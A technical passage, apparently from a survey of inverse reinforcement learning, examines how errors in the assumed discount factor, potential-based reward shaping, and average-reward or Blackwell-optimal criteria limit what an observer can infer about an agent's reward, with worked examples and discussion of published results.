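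d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. In the two-place world, the distance between the shaped reward and the true one is 0 when γ′ is below 0.95 and 1 when it is above. At exactly 0.95 the distance is 0.5, because the shaped reward ranks all policies equally.

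The distance also limits how much someone can lose by relying on an inferred reward. Suppose they switch to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as their old one. Their loss, measured by the true reward as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. There is also always a switch of this kind that loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

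With this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that a model that ignores shaping cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor is even slightly wrong. This holds wherever actions matter, and whichever discount factor one uses to compute the distance. They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly perpendicular rewards, but by their own formula perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. A guarantee of 0.5 would still be weak, because an observer could have it without any data by reporting that the agent is indifferent to everything. The reward she reported would be at a distance of exactly 0.5 from any true reward that favours some policies over others.

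The proof starts from a reward R† that is a pure shaping term at one discount factor but favours some policies over others at another. An agent with the first discount factor ignores both R† and −R†, so it behaves the same way under either. At the other discount factor, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders and are at distance 1 from each other. Let γ₁ be the discount factor the observer assumes, γ₂ the agent's real one, and γ₃ the one used to judge the result.

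- If γ₃ differs from γ₁, the observer's own model cannot separate R† from −R†, and her answer could be either.
- If γ₃ equals γ₁, it must differ from γ₂. Two agents with γ₂, one pursuing R† and the other −R†, would then act identically and lead the observer to the same answer. No reward can be closer than 0.5 to both of two rewards that are 1 apart.

The first case can arise without a mistake. An observer who knows the agent's γ exactly but then uses the inferred reward with a different γ′ is in the same position, as noted in the 2023 paper.

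Getting β or λ wrong is less serious than getting γ wrong, because it only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies intact. But a wrong transition function is as damaging as a wrong γ. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how fast people discount vary widely, so anyone inferring rewards from human behaviour should expect to have γ at least slightly wrong.

### How much a restriction on the reward recovers

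The theorem describes a worst case. A model fails if a single pair of rewards looks the same at one discount factor and different at another, even if nearly all other pairs cause no trouble. The test is also hard to pass for reasons unrelated to discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that if the policy varies continuously with the reward, as it does for both noisy models, then arbitrarily small errors in the observed choice frequencies rule out any guarantee below a distance of 1. Every real dataset contains such errors. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the data alone guarantee nothing at a new discount factor, but we can infer little from it about how wrong a typical observer will be.

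The counterexamples assume that the potential can be any size, but an observer who knows something about the reward can rule out many potentials. Suppose she knows that every step in the two-place world has a reward between −1 and 1. All four shaped rewards must fit in that range, which restricts Φ(y) − Φ(x) to between about −1.32 and 0.79. For a planner more patient than the agent, the leftover can then reduce the true reward of 0.5 by at most 0.08, so y remains the better place at every γ′ above 0.9. For less patient planners, y remains better down to about γ′ = 0.52, below which some permitted rewards favour x. The bound has to be reasonably tight, because a range of −10 to 10 would admit the shaped reward in the first table, which produces the reversal.

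Another restriction, which Skalse and Abate mention in the 2023 paper, is that the agent receives a reward for only one transition. No two such rewards differ by a shaping term, so the ambiguity disappears. They add that the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal. That is right if every move succeeds, since the agent should then reach the transition as soon as it can, but the discount factor can still matter when outcomes are random. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of reaching the rewarded transition and otherwise fails for good, while another is certain but takes five steps longer. If reaching the transition by the shorter route is worth 1, the risky route is worth 0.5, and the certain route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 at γ = 0.8. The first agent therefore takes the certain route and the second takes the risky one. This difference is a real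 effect of patience, which is what an observer wants to predict, whereas the changes produced by the leftover shaping term have nothing to do with the agent.

The observer may instead have picked her reward by one of the four rules in the previous section. All four rules give rewards that fit that section's agent, which chose y 80% of the time, but they lead to different predictions about an agent with the same reward and a different discount factor.

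| Rule | Chooses y at γ′ = 0.5 | At γ′ = 0.9 | At γ′ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing x pays 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Staying put pays 0 | 99.9% | 80% | 53% |
| Rewards in each place sum to 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pay depends only on the current place | 68% | 80% | 82% |

None of the rules reverses the preference, because none builds in a large enough potential, but their results still differ a lot. Under the second rule, the one-time reward of 13.86 for reaching y is worth 13.86 × (1 − γ′) per period, which is large for an impatient agent and close to zero for a very patient one. An observer who picks an anchor for convenience is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, a prediction of what more patient agents will do.

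### Choosing a plan for the whole consistent set

If the observer has no good reason to pick one reward, she can look for a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the consistent set and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating what this might cost. They propose choosing the plan x that solves

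min over x of ( max over consistent rewards r of loss(r, x) ),

where, for a planning task, the loss is how far x falls short of the best plan under r. They study tasks with a fixed end date, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, but the same rule makes sense when the discount factor changes.

Suppose the planner in the two-place world is very impatient, with γ′ = 0.3, and rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1. Depending on which consistent reward is true, a step to y could be worth up to 0.29 less or up to 0.97 more than a step to x. Always choosing x could therefore lose up to 0.97 per step, and always choosing y up to 0.29. Choosing y 77% of the time and x otherwise reduces the worst-case average loss to 0.22 per step.

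Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. At γ′ = 0.99 it is zero, since every permitted reward favours y. Without the bound on rewards, it is infinite at any γ′ other than 0.9, and the rule does not help. When the loss is too high, they recommend collecting any further feedback that narrows the set of consistent rewards. One comparison can be enough. If the observer learns that staying at y for a step is at least as rewarding as staying at x, then Φ(y) − Φ(x) is at most 5. The leftover then stays below 0.5 for every γ′ between 0.9 and 1, so she can recommend y to any more patient planner without knowing a bound on the rewards.

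If the observer has to hand over a reward and not a plan, the safest choice under this rule is the centre of the consistent set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli note that this reward need not belong to the set, so the best compromise may not explain the agent's behaviour. They choose the rule because they assume no probabilities over rewards, but it gives full weight to the worst reward in the set, however implausible. An observer with good reason to think some rewards more likely than others could reasonably prefer to use those probabilities.

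### Assuming a lower discount factor on purpose

So far the observer has known the agent's choice probabilities, or something close to them. With only a few demonstrations, she may do better to assume a discount factor that she knows to be too low. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict optimiser with discount factor γ₀ and an observer who both infers the reward and plans with it at a lower value, γ̂. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the agent's own by no more than

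(2R_max / (1 − γ̂)²) × √( log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

Here N is the number of observed choices, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that some permitted reward would make optimal at γ̂. The first term is the loss from fitting a reward to too little data, and it grows with γ̂. The second is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, and it falls to zero as γ̂ reaches γ₀. An intermediate γ̂ may therefore give the smallest total.

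The formula explains the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 × R_max, but at γ̂ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90 × R_max. The first term also relies on the claim that a lower γ̂ leaves fewer possible policies, with only one at γ̂ = 0. That is true only if all the permitted rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward. An observer who can set the reward of every action separately can make any deterministic policy optimal at γ̂ = 0, so a low discount factor doesn't reduce the number of possible policies. The experiments used more restricted rewards, which depended on the agent's location or on features of that location.

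Xu and colleagues ran four tasks on grids, with ten random environments for each. The agent had nine actions, moved at random 10% of the time and had a true discount factor of 0.99.

| Task | Grid | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10, with 10 coloured objects | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its outer colour |
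| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10, with 10 coloured objects | 1 near both colours, −1 near the second colour alone, 0 elsewhere |

They tested a version of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For the maximum-entropy method, they varied the number of steps the observer looks ahead instead of the discount factor. The true number was 20. They scored each learned policy by counting the states in which its action differed from the expert's.

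In all four tasks, and with every amount of data, both methods made the fewest errors at a horizon shorter than the true one. When data were limited, errors generally fell as γ̂ rose to a middle value, then climbed steeply. The best γ̂ was high with very little data, because looking ahead helps the observer guess what the expert would do in states missing from the data. It fell once there was enough data to overfit, and rose again as more data made overfitting less of a problem. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method already made few errors at low values of γ̂, since it could copy the expert state by state.

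To choose γ̂ from the data alone, Xu and colleagues drew 20 candidates between 0 and 0.99, fitted a reward at each using 80% of the data, and kept the candidate that best predicted the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing γ̂ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The selected value had to be below 0.99 because all the candidates were, so the evidence for a shorter horizon comes instead from their test of the true value, 0.99, which produced clearly more errors.

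These results do not conflict with the theorems of Skalse and Abate. Xu and colleagues infer the reward and plan with it at the same γ̂, so no leftover term arises. They also score the policy on how well it matches the expert's actions, and do not score how well the reward matches the expert's goals. A reward inferred this way is useful only with the γ̂ used to infer it. If an engineer took a reward fitted at 0.8 and planned with it at 0.99 because 0.99 is the expert's true discount factor, the leftover term would return, with every potential in the fitted reward multiplied by −0.19.

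## What average-reward and Blackwell-optimal agents reveal

Even a small error in γ can spoil an inferred reward, so an observer might prefer a behaviour model without γ. She could assume that the agent maximises its long-run average reward or is Blackwell-optimal. She then doesn't have to guess how impatient the agent is, but she learns much less about rewards that come only once.

### Gain and bias

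For a fixed policy, the discounted value from state s splits into parts as γ approaches 1:

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + b(s) + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

Here g(s) is the gain, or long-run average, and b(s) is the bias, which adds up how far each reward lies above or below it:

b(s) = E[ (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + … ].

If the policy repeats a fixed cycle, this running total never settles, and the bias is the level it oscillates around. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the expansion to Blackwell's 1962 paper. As γ approaches 1, the gain term grows without limit while the bias stays the same, so any advantage in gain eventually outweighs any advantage in bias.

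At the fork, the vanishing terms happen to be exactly zero:

| Action | Discounted value | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | 1/(1 − γ) + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Save | 2/(1 − γ) − 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Save with bonus | 2/(1 − γ) − 1 | 2 | −1 |

Spending has the highest bias because it pays 3 in the first period, 2 more than its usual income of 1. The two saving paths start below their usual income of 2, one by 2 and the other by 1.

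In other cases, the terms that vanish as γ approaches 1 can determine which policy is Blackwell-optimal. Suppose two routes lead to a final state that gives no reward. One gives a reward of 2 immediately, and the other gives 1 immediately and 1 a period later. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first is better by 1 − γ. This difference vanishes as γ approaches 1, but it is positive for every γ below 1, so only the first route is Blackwell-optimal. In 1969 Arthur Veinott extended the sequence of criteria beyond gain and bias to every later term of the expansion. He showed that a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is still among the best after a finite number of these criteria have been applied in order, and that this number depends on the number of states.

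Planning algorithms can work in the same order. In *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, Solms (2021) describes policy iteration as improving the gain as far as possible before improving the bias.

### "Spend" without a discount factor

Suppose again that the observer knows the layout of the fork but none of the payments, and sees a strict optimiser spend. Let u be the up-front pay from spending minus the up-front pay on the bonus path, and let d be the same difference in later income per period. For a discounting agent, the inequality from before becomes

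d ≥ −u × (1 − γ)/γ.

The weight on u is the interest rate, which falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

| Assumption about the agent | What "spend" implies |
|---|---|
| Discounts at γ = 0.5 | d ≥ −u |
| Discounts at γ = 0.99 | d ≥ −0.0101u |
| Maximises the long-run average | d ≥ 0 |
| Is Blackwell-optimal | d > 0, or d = 0 and u ≥ 0 |

An observer who assumes the average criterion therefore learns something about d but nothing about u.

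A Blackwell-optimal agent compares its options lexicographically, by later income first and by up-front payment only if the later incomes are equal. Assuming Blackwell optimality therefore rules out only one case that the average criterion allows, in which d is exactly zero and spending pays less up front. If the observer thinks the incomes could be any real numbers and has no particular reason to expect a tie, that case has probability zero and she learns the same thing from either assumption.

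But the layout of the world can guarantee a tie, as when plain saving and saving with the bonus lead to the same state and therefore to the same later income. If a Blackwell-optimal agent chooses to save with the bonus, the observer can conclude that this option gives at least as much immediate reward as plain saving. She could not conclude this from an average-reward agent's choice, because that agent has no reason to prefer either option. The contrast is sharper in tasks that end, where every policy has a gain of zero and the observer learns nothing about the rewards from an average-reward agent's choices. In such tasks the bias is the total reward, so each choice by a Blackwell-optimal agent shows that the chosen route collects at least as large a total as the alternatives.

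An observer cannot infer an exchange rate between one-off payments and permanent income from the choices of an average-reward or Blackwell-optimal agent. By watching a discounting agent make enough different choices, she could work out how large a one-off payment it would accept for giving up a reward of 1 in every period. A Blackwell-optimal agent would not accept any one-off payment for this, however large.

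### The soft-optimal formula without discounting

A soft-optimal agent with the average criterion maximises the long-run average of R + λH, the reward plus the weighted entropy bonus. Suppose that it can get from every state to every other, so that the best attainable average, g, is the same wherever it starts. Its choice rule looks like the discounted one with γ set to 1, except that it subtracts g at every step:

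π(a|s) = exp( (f(s, a) + E[v(s′)] − g − v(s)) / λ ).

Here v(s) measures how good it is to be in s compared with other states, as the bias does. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + g + v(s) − E[v(s′)].

As in the discounted theorem of Cao and colleagues, the observer may choose v freely. She may choose the number g as well. To check that the resulting reward really produces the observed policy π, let a rival policy π′ collect reward and entropy bonus for T steps from state s₀. The values of v cancel between neighbouring steps, and the expected total is

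Tg + v(s₀) − E[v(s_T)] − λ × (the expected sum of D over the T steps).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π′ from π in the rival's current state. It measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Dividing by T and letting T grow removes both remaining values of v, so the rival's long-run average is g minus λ times its average divergence from π. The observed policy earns g, and no rival earns more.

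With n states, the observer has chosen n values of v and one value of g. Adding the same constant to every value of v changes nothing, because the constant enters the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, as with discounting. Solms describes the same extra degree of freedom in evaluating a policy when the reward is known. There are n equations for n biases and a gain, so the bias of one state is usually set to zero.

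The table shows two of the possible rewards, with λ = 1 and g = 0, for the two-place world where the agent chooses y 80% of the time from either place.

| Step | Frequency | Reward if v(x) = v(y) = 0 | Reward if v(x) = 0 and v(y) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at x | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from x to y | 80% | −0.22 | −2.22 |
| Stay at y | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Move from y to x | 20% | −1.61 | 0.39 |

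Only the rewards for moving depend on v, so the observer knows that the reward per period is 1.39 higher for staying at y than for staying at x. She could not learn this about an agent with γ = 0.9. She still can't tell whether the agent likes arriving at y.

The column with v = 0 is the log-policy again. It fits the behaviour of a myopic agent, an agent with any discount factor and an average-reward agent, so no pattern of choices in this world could show that the average criterion is wrong.

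### When the average and Blackwell criteria agree

The same calculation shows that a soft-optimal agent in a connected world has only one best long-run policy, π. Another policy does as well as π only if it matches π in every state that it keeps visiting. Since π takes every action some of the time, it eventually reaches every state. Any policy that matches π in this way therefore reaches every state too, so it must be π. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) notes that the entropy bonus also makes the optimal policy unique for a discounting agent.

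Because the average criterion gives a unique policy, it leaves no ties for the finer criteria to break. As γ approaches 1, the soft-optimal policies of discounting agents converge to this same policy. The discounted value of any state is the value of a fixed reference state plus the difference between the two. The reference value multiplied by 1 − γ tends to g, and the differences stay bounded because an agent in a worse state can reach a better one in a finite expected time. Substituting this sum into the discounted formula therefore gives the average-reward formula in the limit.

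For a soft-optimal agent, the limit of the discounted policies as γ approaches 1 agrees with the average-reward policy, but it is usually not Blackwell-optimal. A Blackwell-optimal policy must be best at every γ close enough to 1, and a soft-optimal agent's action probabilities normally shift a little with every change in γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist when the set of actions is infinite, and an agent that picks probabilities is in effect choosing from an infinite set.

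The fork is not a connected world, because the agent never returns to it, and average-reward agents behave differently there from soft-optimal agents with γ approaching 1. An entropy bonus collected once has no effect on a long-run average. An average-reward agent at the fork avoids spending, with or without the entropy bonus, and may divide its choices between the two saving paths in any proportion. With λ = 1, soft-optimal agents' choices approach 73% for saving with the up-front bonus and 27% for plain saving as γ approaches 1. An observer could recover the difference of 1 in up-front reward from these proportions.

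For a strict optimiser, a connected world is not enough to make the criteria agree. Dewanto and Gallagher state that if every policy keeps visiting every state, a gain-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. That is right when a single policy has the highest gain, but a tie can break it. Suppose that an agent in state x can earn 1.5 with a 50% chance of being moved to state y, or 1.25 with a 25% chance. In y it earns nothing and always returns to x. Both actions average exactly 1 per period. If p is the chance of moving, the discounted value from x is

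1/(1 − γ) + p/(1 + γp),

which is higher for p = 0.5 than for p = 0.25 at every γ above 0. A Blackwell-optimal agent takes the 1.5, while an average-reward agent could do either.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with the average criterion

Wu and colleagues built an algorithm for average-reward agents in 2023, and knew of no well-established convergence analysis for the problem before theirs. They assume that under every policy the agent keeps returning to every state with at least some minimum frequency, which makes the gain independent of the starting state. The fork and any task that ends violate this assumption. So does the two-place world, because the agent could stay at x for ever.

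Their method, Inverse Policy Mirror Descent, starts with a guess at the reward and repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how good each action is under the current reward and policy, relative to the long-run average.
2. It shifts the policy towards the better actions, keeping the bonus for randomness.
3. It adjusts the reward to raise the expert's average relative to that of the current policy.

The reward stops changing when no small adjustment would favour the expert more. Each round improves the policy only a little, so the algorithm does not have to solve a complete planning problem for every candidate reward. Wu and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to come within ε of a stopping point, apart from errors in estimating the action values. When a neural network represents the reward, the stopping point may not be the best one available.

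The experiments compare the method with IQ-Learn and f-IRL on simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark. IQ-Learn represents the reward through learned action values, without a separate reward step. f-IRL is designed to match how often the expert visits each state. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Robot | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Average-reward method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,909 | 3,083 | 3,564 | 4,115 |
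| Half-Cheetah | 9,132 | 11,259 | 12,634 | 15,467 |
| Walker | 5,155 | 5,378 | 5,423 | 5,323 |
| Ant | 3,486 | 5,460 | 4,053 | 5,783 |
| Humanoid | 661 | 3,580 | 7,379 | 7,137 |

The average-reward method scored highest of the three on every robot except Ant, where f-IRL beat it clearly. Its largest win was on Humanoid, with about twice the score of f-IRL. (Wu and colleagues could not reproduce the published result for IQ-Learn on that robot, so the 661 says little about IQ-Learn.)

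These wins are hard to attribute to the average criterion. When Wu and colleagues gave their policy-learning step the true reward, it scored 10,249 on Humanoid, against 6,923 for soft actor-critic, a standard discounted algorithm. A better learner could therefore explain the Humanoid result, whatever the criterion. Isolating the criterion's effect would require running the same algorithm with and without discounting, and they did not report such a comparison.

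The experts were not average-reward agents either. According to the appendix, Wu and colleagues trained them with soft actor-critic for five million steps. They give a discount factor of 0.99 for the expert in their reward-recovery experiment and for the soft actor-critic agents in their ordinary reinforcement-learning tests. The table therefore shows that an average-reward model can imitate experts trained by a discounted method. This is expected from the formula, because in a connected world any soft-optimal behaviour is optimal for an average-reward agent under some reward.

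The reward-recovery experiment bears more directly on what the agent wants. Wu and colleagues trained experts on two control tasks, Pendulum and LunarLanderContinuous, and gave each method 11 of the experts' trajectories. They compared the inferred rewards with the true ones on steps from four episodes. The average-reward method did better than IQ-Learn on both tasks, as measured by the span seminorm, which is the largest error minus the smallest.

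The span is unaffected by a constant added to every reward, as it should be, since the constant only changes g. But the span does depend on v. Suppose the left-hand rewards in the two-place table are the true ones and a method returns the right-hand ones. Its errors are 0, −2, 0 and 2, so it gets a span of 4, although no amount of behaviour could distinguish the two sets of rewards. A method that happened to return v = 0 would get a perfect score without having learned anything more. The span also counts a difference in scale as an error, although an observer who doesn't know λ cannot recover the scale.

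The expert's discount factor causes a further mismatch. The true reward fits the discounted formula with γ = 0.99, and writing it in the average-reward form requires an extra term of 0.01E[v(s′)]. If the expert's values differ by 100 between the best and worst states, that term can vary by as much as 1 per step. In the experiment, one method's inferred rewards were closer to the designer's on these two tasks, but this could reflect how each method picks among equally good explanations. For example, Wu and colleagues added a small penalty on the size of the reward. A fairer test would first subtract whichever v(s) − E[v(s′)] brings the two rewards closest together, then measure the span of what is left.

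In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from a single agent to a large population. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others rather than to particular individuals. They keep the assumption that every policy leads to a unique long-run pattern of visits. The usual proof that repeated updates converge on the right values fails without a discount factor, so they repair it by subtracting a part common to all the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, so they shrink errors at each update much as a discount factor would.

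In their two simulations, of malware spreading through a network and of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'. This again tests imitation. The expert population's distribution also stays fixed, so the data do not show how an agent's rewards would change if the others behaved differently.

### The Blackwell threshold depends on the reward

No published inverse method appears to exist for Blackwell-optimal agents. The obvious way to build one would be to use the Blackwell discount factor. A strict optimiser whose γ is above that threshold behaves exactly like a Blackwell-optimal agent, so an observer could run any discounted method with a γ certain to exceed it.

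At the fork, the word "every" in the definition of this threshold mattered only at γ = 2/3, but in an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik it moves the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4. The first action gives an immediate reward of 1. The second and third give nothing at first and have discounted values of 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second action is better than the first when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the third only equals the first, at γ = 3/4. Taking the immediate 1 is Blackwell-optimal, and is a best choice at every γ from 1/2 upwards. But an agent with γ = 3/4 might still take the third action, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4. Taking the immediate 1 also doesn't show that an agent is patient, because an agent with γ below 1/4 takes it too. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, as γ rises, the optimal policy can alternate between two policies any number of times.

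They also prove an upper bound. For a process with n states, the threshold is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / ( 2N^(N/2+2) × (L + 1)^N ), N = 2n − 1, L = 2n × r_max × m^(2n) × 4^n.

Here m is a common denominator for all the rewards and probabilities, and r_max is the largest numerator among the rewards. The fork has three states, with m = 1 and r_max = 3, so η is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The true threshold for the fork is 2/3. Double-precision arithmetic would round 1 − η to exactly 1. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that even a less extreme γ can be too close to 1 in practice, because rounding errors hide everything beyond the gain and the bias.

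Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain much better bounds by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They work with the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ and show that its threshold value is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. If rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and M is a common denominator for the probabilities, no coefficient needs to be larger than

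2W × M^(n−1) × C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At the fork this comes to 36. A classical result of Cauchy's then implies that no positive root is below 1/37, so the Blackwell discount factor is at most 37/38, or about 0.974.

Better bounds cannot help when the threshold is extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of worlds that work like a lottery. In a version with five states, the agent can do nothing or buy a ticket for 3 units of reward. The ticket wins if four events, each with a 10% chance, happen in a row, and winning brings a reward of 1 per period forever. A Blackwell-optimal agent keeps buying tickets until it wins, but a discounting agent buys them only if its γ is above about 0.99997.

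All these bounds take the rewards, or at least their size and coarseness, as given. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that some such information is necessary. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and receive 0, or accept a one-time reward of −1 to enter a state that yields ε per period forever. Entering is Blackwell-optimal for any positive ε, but the discount threshold is 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. A planner who knows ε can compute the threshold, but an observer is trying to infer ε, so for her the argument is circular. If she sees an agent with γ = 0.99 stay put, she can treat it as Blackwell-optimal only if she already knows that ε isn't between 0 and 0.0101. If she assumes Blackwell optimality without knowing this, she will conclude that ε is zero or negative, even though it may be positive.

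The mistake is small both in this example and at the fork. If all payments lie between −1 and 1, u is at most 2, and an observer who reads "spend" as d ≥ 0 when the agent's γ is 0.99 is wrong by at most about 0.02 per period. The mistake can be far larger when the better income takes a long time to reach. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε every period, or walk for H steps without reward to a state that gives a reward of 1 per period. Walking is better only if γ is above ε^(1/H), which is about 0.995 when ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore stays, and an observer who assumes it is Blackwell-optimal concludes that the distant state gives a reward of at most 0.01 per period, when the true figure is 1.

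Even if the observer knew the threshold, searching for a reward would pose a technical problem. At the fork, the rewards with u = −1 and d = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all explain why a Blackwell-optimal agent spends, but their limit, with u = −1 and d = 0, does not. An algorithm that approaches its answer in small steps can therefore end at a reward that fails to explain the behaviour.

The observer can avoid both difficulties by assuming that every reward is a whole number between −W and W. She can then compute the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues in advance, choose a γ above it and search the finite list of possible rewards for those that make the observed choices optimal. At the fork, with W = 3, any γ above 0.974 is high enough. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which choices are optimal, so the assumption means that the agent never distinguishes between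 rewards that differ by less than 1/W of the largest one allowed. The observer would have to know this before she started, because a smaller difference could reverse a Blackwell-optimal choice, and her search would have excluded it.

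## What happens to shaping terms as the discount factor approaches 1

An observer who has no inverse method for Blackwell-optimal agents might run a discounted method at γ = 0.99 or 0.999 and give the inferred reward to a planner that doesn't discount. That reward may still differ from the true one by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). When the planner sums rewards, most of this term cancels between steps, leaving a remainder of −(1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step. The remainder vanishes as γ approaches 1 if Φ stays bounded, but the agent's choices put no limit on Φ. If Φ grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the remainder doesn't shrink.

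### A potential that stays the same

If Φ does not depend on γ, the shaping term approaches the undiscounted form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as γ approaches 1. Over T steps, these undiscounted terms add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is at most the gap between the highest and lowest potential. Their average per step therefore goes to zero as T grows, so shaping does not change any policy's gain (its long-run average reward). Dai and Walter (2019) give this proof in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*.

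Dai and Walter use the result to ask how shaping affects learning. In their example, an agent tries to move between two states and succeeds 5% of the time. In the worse state it receives 0.89 whether it tries to leave or not, so a learner can't tell from the immediate reward which action is better. A potential of 0.1 on the better state raises the reward for trying to leave the worse state to 0.895 and lowers the reward for trying to leave the better state from 0.9 to 0.895. The gains are unchanged, but the better action in each state now has the higher immediate reward. However, they prove that in a large class of worlds, shaping changes their measure of difficulty by at most a factor of two.

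Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as a gradient, and at γ = 1 their definition reduces to the ordinary gradient on a graph, the difference in potential between the two ends of a step. The total around any closed loop is then zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against reading this as "no shaping reward on a loop", because single steps can still carry large rewards of either sign. With discounting, the total is usually not zero. A loop of L steps from state s has a total shaping reward of −(1 − γᴸ)Φ(s). In the two-place world with Φ(y) = 10 and Φ(x) = 0, going from y to x and back gives a total of −1.9 at γ = 0.9 and −0.199 at γ = 0.99. Staying at y for two steps gives an agent with the matching γ the same total, so the shaping doesn't affect its choice between the two.

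Shaping can change which policy an average-reward planner chooses, because the planner adds the same rewards without discounting. Shaping designed for discount factor γ lowers a policy's gain by (1 − γ) times the long-run average of Φ under that policy. With Φ fixed, this reduction shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. A finite world has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap between the highest gain and the next highest. Once (1 − γ) times the spread of Φ is below that gap, shaping can no longer make a policy optimal if its original gain was below the highest.

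*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The shaped reward may then favour a different policy even under the average-reward criterion. A learner can still recover the policy favoured by the original reward by adding the potential back to its learned action values before choosing an action.

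### Constants become a separate freedom

Skalse and Abate note that adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. To add 1 to every reward, the potential has to be −10 at γ = 0.9, −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, no potential can add a nonzero constant to every reward, because the shaping terms from any potential sum to zero around a loop, whereas the constant adds c at every step.

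With n states, the number of free dimensions stays at n when γ reaches 1. When γ is below 1, there is one for each state's potential. At γ = 1, raising all the potentials by the same amount has no effect, so the potentials provide only n − 1 dimensions if possible steps link all the states. Adding a constant to every reward is then a separate freedom, which brings the total back to n, as in the average-reward formula.

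The algebra also shows that the two descriptions join up. Write the potential as a diverging constant plus a fixed part φ:

Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) + φ(s).

The shaping term is then c + γφ(s′) − φ(s), which tends to c + φ(s′) − φ(s) as γ approaches 1. Every reward change that doesn't affect an average-reward agent's behaviour is therefore a limit of discounted shaping terms. The space of these changes and the space of discounted shaping terms both have n dimensions, so the limit contains no other changes.

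The reward that a method selects from the family can still jump at γ = 1. Jenner and colleagues represent each family by the reward whose divergence is zero, meaning that in each state the total reward on outgoing steps equals γ times the total on incoming steps. They prove that every family has exactly one such member, which also has the smallest sum of squares. A reward of 1 for each of the four steps in the two-place world shows the jump. At any γ below 1, this reward is pure shaping, so its representative is zero everywhere. At γ = 1, the totals balance because each place has two outgoing and two incoming steps, so the representative is the original reward of 1. The jump doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because the constant has no effect on that choice at any γ.

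### Reward centering

The diverging constant causes trouble for learning programs. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes subtracting the average reward from every reward before learning. Its example is a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two, so the average reward is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
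| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
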